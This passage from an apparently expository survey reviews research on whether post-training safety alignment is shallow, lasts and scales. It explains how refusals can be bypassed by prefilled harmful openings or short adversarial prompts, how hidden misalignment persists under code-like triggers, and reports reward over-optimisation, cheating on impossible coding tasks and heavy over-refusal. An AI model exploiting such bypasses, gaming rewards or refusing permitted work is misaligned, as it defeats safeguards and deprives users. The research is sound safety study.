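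Null-space policy optimisation protects what happens inside each layer. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model before training and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix *W*. If *K* holds those inputs as columns and training changes *W* by Δ, the layer's outputs stay the same whenever ΔK = 0:

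$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

Niu and colleagues found the directions that the recorded inputs hardly use and restricted every update to those directions. If a layer had two inputs and the second were zero in every recorded example, training could freely change how the layer responds to the second without changing its output on those examples. This holds for updates of any size. But real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so the method needs a threshold for how little use is acceptable, which makes the protection approximate.

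The table gives results before and after safety training. The safety tests differ between methods, so the safety column can't rank them. The last column shows the largest fall on any other ability test in the main results, which makes every method look somewhat worse than it is:

| Method | Model | Safety | MMLU | Largest other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 → 99.8 | 63.8 → 63.6 | Chat win rate, 96.2 → 93.2 |
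| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2 → 99.5 | 71.7 → 71.7 | Under 0.1 |
| Orthogonal | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 → 94.5 | 71.1 → 70.0 | IFEval, 67.3 → 57.7 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.8 → 97.1 | 73.5 → 70.6 | Altered wording (AdvGLUE), 77.6 → 72.4 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek 1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 41.4 → 40.0 | MATH-500, 79.8 → 77.8 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 48.6 → 50.4 | LiveCodeBench, 39.8 → 33.7 |
| | DeepSeek 14B | 60.8 → 94.3 | 67.7 → 64.6 | MATH-500, 94.0 → 93.2 |
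| | DeepSeek-R1 671B | 38.0 → 73.0 | 86.6 → 85.3 | No other test |

Null-space optimisation has the best results for preserving ability. In tests by Niu and colleagues, DPO on safety labels cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 62.6, while null-space optimisation left it at 76.4. They also compared the method with the usual KL penalty. Reinforcement learning without a penalty made the model safe but damaged its abilities, and adding the penalty preserved the abilities but lost much of the safety. Null-space optimisation preserved both. It was also faster than the penalty, taking 85 seconds per step on Llama instead of 108, because it doesn't need to run a second model. But the starting models were already fairly safe on this test, so the method had less to change than the others did.

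Orthogonal projection reduced the loss but did not remove it. Llama's instruction-following score fell by 10 points, compared with 24 after safety training alone. The projection protects different abilities depending on which examples the gradient comes from. In a DPO experiment on Qwen, the score on SimpleQA, a hard test of facts, fell from 3.3 to 1.9 when the gradient came from helpfulness data. A gradient from truthfulness data kept the score at 3.2 but did less for helpfulness, while using both kinds of data protected both abilities.

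With SAVeR², the average score on five tests of ability rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the smallest model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.3 to 73.8 for the next. Safety improved greatly with almost no loss of ability. Projection probably explains only part of this result. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 instead of 93.1, and 32.5 on programming instead of 33.7. Training on reasoning problems at the same time, a form of replay, seems to have helped at least as much. The method also keeps only the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety update but gives the least protection to the kinds of problem that safety training is most likely to harm.

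The method runs on a 671-billion-parameter model with 1,024 processors, but the MMLU score is little evidence about reasoning. The 1.3-point fall is probably real because the test has so many questions.

SAVeR² protects mathematics and code, but it can also make a model too cautious, which tests of ability don't measure. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model whose safety scores appear in the table refused 47.7 percent of harmless requests chosen to sound risky, up from 4.7 percent before training. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3 percent but lowered safety by about 3 points.

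### Whether the price is fixed

For the models tested, the loss of ability that came with a given gain in safety varied with the training data and method. This contradicts one reading of the claim in *Safety Tax* that the trade-off seems unavoidable, which is that a given gain in safety always brings the same loss. The same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model became about equally safe with two versions of a dataset, but lost 39 points with one and 9 with the other. Llama 3 8B lost 13 points in school mathematics under DPO and none under null-space optimisation, with similar safety on most tests. Different teams have now reported losses near zero with different methods.

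A weaker reading is that some loss always remains, though it may be small. No set of benchmarks can refute this. The projection methods mostly protect mathematics, code, knowledge and helpfulness, and their developers test largely the same abilities. *CapTrack* found that training can leave such scores intact while performance in other languages falls sharply, so a method that shows an average loss of zero on five or seven tests may still cause losses elsewhere.

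There is also some direct evidence that protecting abilities limits how much safety can improve. When Niu and colleagues raised the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because the updates had fewer directions left. Young's geometric theory would predict this, since each protected ability takes away directions in which safety could improve. With 1,000 protected examples, safety still improved greatly with almost no measured loss of ability. Nobody has shown how much safety could improve if a developer tried to protect everything a model can do.

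## Testing whether post-training alignment lasts

A developer who has aligned a model without damaging it still needs to know whether the alignment will last. Alignment generalises if the model behaves well in situations unlike those in its training. It survives further training if someone can later teach the model another task, such as summarising legal documents, without making it less safe. It withstands attack if people who try to make the model behave badly fail. Each of these properties needs its own test, because a model can have one without the others. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests in languages its safety data didn't include, but stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it on harmless data.

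Many people who expect alignment to fail these tests start from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the strong version of the view that post-training selects from what the model learned in pretraining.

### How little it takes to make an assistant

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. In 43 percent of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's. The figure was 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Later that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* closed much of the gap between base models and assistants without further training, by putting the same prompt before every request. It also found that base and aligned models agree on the most likely next token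 at most positions.

These results are stronger evidence about style than about safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the resulting model responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Agreement at most token positions can also be misleading, because a single token may determine whether the model refuses or complies, and the rest of the answer follows from it.

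The hypothesis was also vague about what counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* made it measurable through the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ with model } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the measure puts all three kinds of evidence on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper bound.

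A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on school mathematics from under 30 percent to 72.2 percent. Reaching a base model's best score could still require a program of gigabytes. Post-training made such long programs unnecessary, but this may be partly because it had included the training data for these tests.

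The experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, but did not cover values or refusals. They also measured how much information it takes to bring out a behaviour, which may differ from how much it takes to remove one. The paper suggests applying the measure to unsafe tasks, which would test more directly whether alignment lasts. Reasoning may fit the hypothesis less well than style does, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues.

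In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of a model one at a time and measured how each affected its preference for a desired answer. Some parts pushed towards the answer and others against it. DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but some remained. This may be what selection looks like inside a model. The results show that old tendencies can persist beneath improved behaviour, but the tasks were factual answers, film-review sentiment and summaries, so they don't show that unsafe tendencies always persist.

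### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found one way alignment can be superficial. They compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the versions was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

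Making the base models begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma, with no alignment training. The models had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening, so post-training could make them look safe just by making the opening more likely.

A little arithmetic shows the danger. Split a harmful answer *h* into its first token and the rest:

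$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of an unwanted answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.00009, which looks excellent on a test. But if anything gets the model past the first token, it will probably produce the rest of the answer.

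Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings for training to correct.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to supply the missing examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained it on its own answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its usefulness. All figures are percentages:

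| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a bad opening of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Harmful answers to prompts optimised by computer | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Harmful answers under altered sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Win rate on a chat benchmark | 51.8 | 49.5 |

The shallowness therefore came partly from a gap in the data, and filling that gap reduced usefulness only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) got a deeper effect from preference training itself by training in stages. This suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and the suppression continued well into the answer.

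"Shallow" here refers to a position in the answer, not to what the model can recognise. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmful content inside a model become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signs are clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model evidently has information it doesn't use to stop itself.

Further training is a harder test of alignment. After very brief training on harmful examples, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the opening tokens of its answers changed most. Training it to summarise conversations, a harmless task, still raised the rate to 23.4 percent. When Qi and colleagues limited how much training could change the first five tokens, summarisation training raised the rate to only 3.2 percent, and the summaries were nearly as good. But when trained on school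 mathematics, the model scored 37.4 with the restriction and 41.7 without it. A company can impose this restriction on fine-tuning that it runs for customers, but not on people who have downloaded the weights.

### Whether a large dataset pulls the model back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general explanation for why alignment is fragile, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text. Storing a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and a large dataset influences the best compromise more than a small one.

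Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a little new data. As D₃ grows, the fit to both older datasets gets worse. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses them, and *l* is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

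The proof assumes a particular distribution of text, and it treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together. Real training happens in sequence, and recent data can have far more influence than its share of the total. The assumption also weakens the theorem as an argument about timing. In a combined dataset, order makes no difference, so the same small amount of alignment data would be just as vulnerable if the model saw it first. (*Beyond Safe Data* did find that safety taught during pretraining held up better in small models, but this theorem doesn't explain why.)

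In the first of their two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during SFT, then trained later snapshots to imitate earlier ones and earlier ones to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier snapshot gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and one text may be easier to predict.

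In the second test, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

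This pattern is worrying, but it may instead arise because larger models learn faster from any examples, including bad ones. Training a model on the opposite behaviour can't show whether it is returning to its pretrained behaviour or learning something new, but training it on neutral text could. The effect also appeared in models trained to write positive film reviews, so it isn't specific to safety.

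### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Further training can also fail to remove unwanted behaviour. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair the model with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

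The repaired model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the eight questions in the usual test, such as how to make money quickly. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Both rates come from only a few misaligned answers. With 100 answers to each question from each of three training runs, 0.41 percent is about ten out of 2,400, and the lower rate is about one. However, Dubiński and colleagues repeated the result with other harmless data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect was also much larger when they mixed the good and bad data instead of training on them one after the other. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less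 than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard test and 22.3 percent of the time with the code-like prompt.

They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. They used this method to train GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, the original training prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time. The rate was 11.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, and similar but harmless prompts no longer had any effect. On-policy data therefore helped here, as it does with forgetting, though less consistently in other models.

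The researchers planted the misbehaviour themselves, on a small scale, and the later training greatly reduced it. But in ordinary post-training, too, the unwanted habits come first and the correction second. Good results on standard questions show that a model behaves well on similar questions. To find out whether a correction generalises, developers also have to test the model in contexts that resemble the data that caused the problem.

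### A theorem about prompts

If a bad behaviour survives only in certain contexts, an attacker needs to find one of them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that under certain conditions such a context always exists. People often summarise the theorem as showing that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that alignment leaves with nonzero probability. The KL-penalised objective behind RLHF never reduces a probability exactly to zero, so on this reading the theorem would apply to every model trained that way.

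The proof starts by writing the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A scoring function B rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs two conditions. The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. And as P₋ writes more text, each new sentence must on average distinguish it from P₊ by a KL divergence of more than β. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in RLHF.) Then for any ε above zero, some prompt *s* brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

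$$|s| = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

This happens because the prompt is text that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, so the model increasingly continues the text as P₋ would. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

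Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for Llama models and log(1/α) at 18 to 30. They couldn't extract the model's ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to stand in for it. Prompts from that copy shifted Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model after about three sentences, close to the prediction. β was about five times higher in the chat model than in its base version, which led them to conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

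The popular summary is too strong, however. A model could misbehave in one sentence out of a million, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt could make its bad behaviour more likely. The theorem doesn't cover such a model because it has no component that *keeps* misbehaving. The theorem applies to real models only if they contain such a component, and a positive probability of bad behaviour doesn't establish that they do.

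The evidence is mixed. The rise in GPT-4o's misaligned answers from under 0.4 to 22.3 percent looks like the effect of a cue bringing out a hidden component, although most of its answers were still aligned. But Qi and colleagues' repaired Llama model gave harmful answers only 2.8 percent of the time after 5 tokens of a bad opening and 4.5 percent after 40, while the original model's rate rose from 42.1 to 57.0 percent. The theorem would predict misbehavior after about 40 tokens, or a couple of sentences, so the repaired model seems to recover instead of settling into a bad role. A longer or better-chosen prompt might still defeat it.

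The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, with fixed weights and no outside safeguards. A service that limits the length of prompts or checks answers with a separate classifier can block some attacks that would work on the model alone.

### Training good behaviour that spreads

Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can make a model worse in general. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether narrow training can also make a model better. They gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, one using only OpenAI's standard data. For the other, they replaced 5 percent of that data with difficult conversations from twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, and rewarded fifteen traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction.

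The second model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpful conduct, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the special conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent.

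In a control run, the team kept the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded only general helpfulness. Scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, so the improvement came from rewarding good conduct rather than from the conversations alone. There was also no measurable alignment tax. Accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4 to 30.5 percent on a software engineering test. Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, but where both models answered, the one rewarded for good conduct still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

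This is strong evidence that post-training can generalise, at least in one company's models and on tests that partly measure the same traits. It's hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment teaches only a format.

The evidence on resistance to attack is encouraging but narrower. Jagadeesh and colleagues told both models to act as a careless medical adviser. On five health and mental health tests, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved about equally when told to act as a careful adviser, so the other model hadn't simply become harder to direct. The careless instruction still lowered its score, and the team didn't test whether longer or more determined attacks would lower it further.

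To test further training, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
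| Compliance with OpenAI's rules of conduct | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The training on good conduct did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but it greatly limited how far the damage spread. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change. Giving the standard model the same bad medical training would show whether this explains the result. Testing both models afterwards on general questions and on prompts that resemble medical consultations would show whether the rest of the damage had disappeared or appeared only in medical contexts.

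## Testing whether post-training scales

The critics' fourth premise is that alignment becomes harder to produce as models grow. This could be true even if alignment spreads and survives in today's models. People who make this claim have at least four different limits in mind. Developers might run out of trustworthy judgements of answers. The reward model might be too inaccurate to optimise against for long. Extra computing might bring ever smaller gains. Or a very long pretraining might leave a model that nobody can alter much without damaging it. These limits need different fixes; more processors, for example, won't help a developer whose reward model scores the wrong answers higher.

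### How far a flawed reward can take a model

To see when a reward model stops helping, researchers need to know the true quality of answers throughout training, and asking people that often is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a stand-in for people. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against them. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

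$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets the rate of gain and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull the true reward back down. (This β isn't the strength of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak comes at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the reward is β*d*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.36, where *d* = 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4. It falls back to zero at a divergence of about 55, so the model is then no better than when it started, even though its score from the reward model is higher than ever. If a more accurate reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to a divergence of 20.

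The reward model makes two kinds of error. The first is random noise. Suppose its score is true quality plus noise, and both vary equally. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then only 1 point better than the mean on average. This noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but doesn't make it fall. The decline in quality comes from the second kind of error, which the reward model makes on answers unlike any it learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training will then push the language model to write answers that are too long.

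Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α barely changed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak true reward. Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter language model, which gained less than the smaller one. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes any sooner. They warn that the pattern may not hold once models can manipulate a reward model deliberately.

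Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the same formula fit DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation.

Fresh judgements may help more. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the extra reward is β*d* log *k*. In the example with β at 0.5, four rounds would raise the reward at *d* = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely as rounds are added, and they didn't test this prediction, but it suggests that the reward ceiling depends partly on how often a developer can collect new judgements.

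### What more comparisons bring

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages only about 4.9. Developers learn from comparisons which draws are good, and the KL divergence limits how selectively the model can choose among them. The tighter of these two limits determines the gain. Developers with few comparisons should therefore keep the model close to its reference, and can let it move further as they collect more.

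They tested the data half of the rule by training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The rule fitted well, and only slightly less well when noise changed a third of the labels. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, that 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by 40 percent, and another tenfold increase adds only 9 percent.

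The exact shape is uncertain because plain log *M* fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, though growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse. The proof also assumes that learning the quality of one answer reveals nothing about any other, whereas a useful reward model has to generalise. The experiment involved choosing among answers that a fixed model had already written, without training that model. Even so, comparisons clearly bring steeply diminishing returns.

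Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same in full RLHF runs, mostly on reasoning tasks. They started from a 9-billion-parameter model that averaged 50.7 percent on five tests. With four sampled answers per prompt, RLHF raised this to 52.3 using a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 using a 32-billion-parameter one. With sixteen answers per prompt, the scores were 53.0 and 53.6, so a larger reward model and more sampling partly substituted for each other. With the larger reward model and sixteen answers, the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 69.4. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model gave better results.

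Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and found that more prompts helped only early in training. The reward rose throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming soon levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a case in which adding newly collected prompts made the model worse, and suggests that good prompts are scarce. Adding training data for the reward model helped more. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's accuracy at picking out correct mathematics answers rose almost in proportion to the number of different questions in its training data.

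The result most favourable to the critics is that RLHF's average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percent as the language model grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters, with the reward model fixed at 32 billion. But a larger model starts with higher scores, which leaves less to gain, and the largest one was trained with a reward model a sixth of its size. The critics claim that a larger model takes more effort to reach a given standard, which neither Hou and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured.

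### More computing on checkable tasks

When a program can check the answers, the reward is exact and the over-optimisation curve doesn't apply in the same way. Returns still diminish. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to measure how success on mathematics problems grows with computing. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

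$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the amount of compute used, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling on that rate, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. When B is 2, close to the value for their best recipe, using twice C_mid gives 80 percent of the total gain, four times gives 94 percent, and eight times gives 98 percent.

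Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it correctly predicted performance at 100,000. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer chains of thought also raised it. A much larger model was easier to improve on these tasks, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

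An S-shaped curve always levels off, so a good fit can't prove a permanent ceiling exists. Training also repeated one set of about 52,000 problems, and harder problems might have given the same model more to learn.

Developers have kept spending more on post-training. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, and that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. For Olmo 3, the original post-training took about a sixth of the total time. These figures describe models from 2025 and are probably too low for the latest ones. A growing share doesn't show that alignment is getting more expensive, since much of the money goes to mathematics, programming and agentic work.

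### How much a long attempt can teach

Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setting, a model could write over 14,000 tokens before it received a single verdict of right or wrong. Pretraining on the same amount of text would correct the model at every token. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

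$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That's 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 when it succeeds one time in a hundred. Doubling the length of an attempt roughly doubles its cost and leaves this limit where it was.

Khatri and colleagues' results fit the argument. Problems on which every attempt gets the same verdict provide no training signal, and leaving them out of the calculation raised the performance ceiling. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time also raised it. Longer chains of thought slowed early progress, as the argument predicts, but led to better final results.

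How much this limit matters depends on what the training has to teach. Most of the information in ordinary text concerns wording and incidental facts, while a verdict directly concerns what the developer wants. Eliciting an ability may also take very little information. At 1 bit per attempt, about six of Khatri and colleagues' batches could in principle supply as much information as the 545-byte program that brought out the Olmo 3 base model's skill at school mathematics. Actual training is far less efficient, but the limit is a serious obstacle mainly for teaching a model large amounts of new knowledge.

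Developers can also get more feedback from each attempt, for example through on-policy distillation. Hou and colleagues tried scoring each step of a solution. This consistently helped them choose better answers in mathematics, where they had labels for the steps, but not in science or programming, where they had none.

A preference comparison has the same limit, since choosing between two whole answers yields at most 1 bit. That's tolerable for short chat answers. But if an agent works for a day, a person might spend hours deciding which of two attempts was better, and there would then be too few judgements to make up for how little information each one provides.

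### New abilities, or old ones made likelier

Researchers also disagree about what all this computing achieves. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues summarise the two sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to succeed on one attempt, but that the base model can solve more problems when both get many attempts. Wen and colleagues (2026) checked the intermediate steps as well as the final answers, and reported that reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can reason through.

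A base model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises that 1 percent to 60, the model becomes far more useful, though it arguably had the ability before. If training lowers it to zero because another approach usually earned the reward, the base model does better on that problem. This happened with the small models trained on written games when the useful switch between tools was rare.

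The measure counts lucky guesses, which favours base models. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses would have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. Checking the reasoning removes lucky guesses, which may explain part of the disagreement. The length of training may explain more. Khatri and colleagues describe another project, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 processor-hours and reported solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about particular training runs than about the limits of reinforcement learning.

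These findings concern tasks with checkable answers. In preference training, too, it is hard to reinforce good behaviour that the model almost never shows. The complaint that training only makes existing behaviour more likely matters less for alignment. A developer who gets a model to be honest 99.9 percent of the time instead of 60 percent has achieved most of what they wanted, even if the base model could already be honest. Preference training also uses a learned reward, so it may reach the over-optimisation peak long before more computing would otherwise stop helping.

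### Damage to heavily pretrained models

The fourth ceiling comes from pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on the same conversations. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did about 3 percent worse on a chat benchmark and about 2 percent worse on a reasoning test than the version with 2.3 trillion. On average, the 3-trillion-token version did no better than one with 1.5 trillion.

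Springer and colleagues attribute this to a model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. The longer they pretrained a model, the more general ability it lost from a change of a given size, even when the change was random noise. A smaller learning rate limited the damage but could also keep the model from fully learning the new task.

The decline did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had reached only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining stage, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900. Nobody has established that this ratio determines when the decline begins. If it does, small models with very long pretraining are most at risk, and the largest models may not reach the decline for some time.

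Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant rate for most of its pretraining. Its sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, when both sensitivity and forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues also pretrained very small models that all finished at a learning rate of zero, and the models pretrained for longer were nevertheless more sensitive.

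If the learning rate is a large part of the cause, the problem may be cheap to reduce. For a small change Δ to the weights, the increase in pretraining loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

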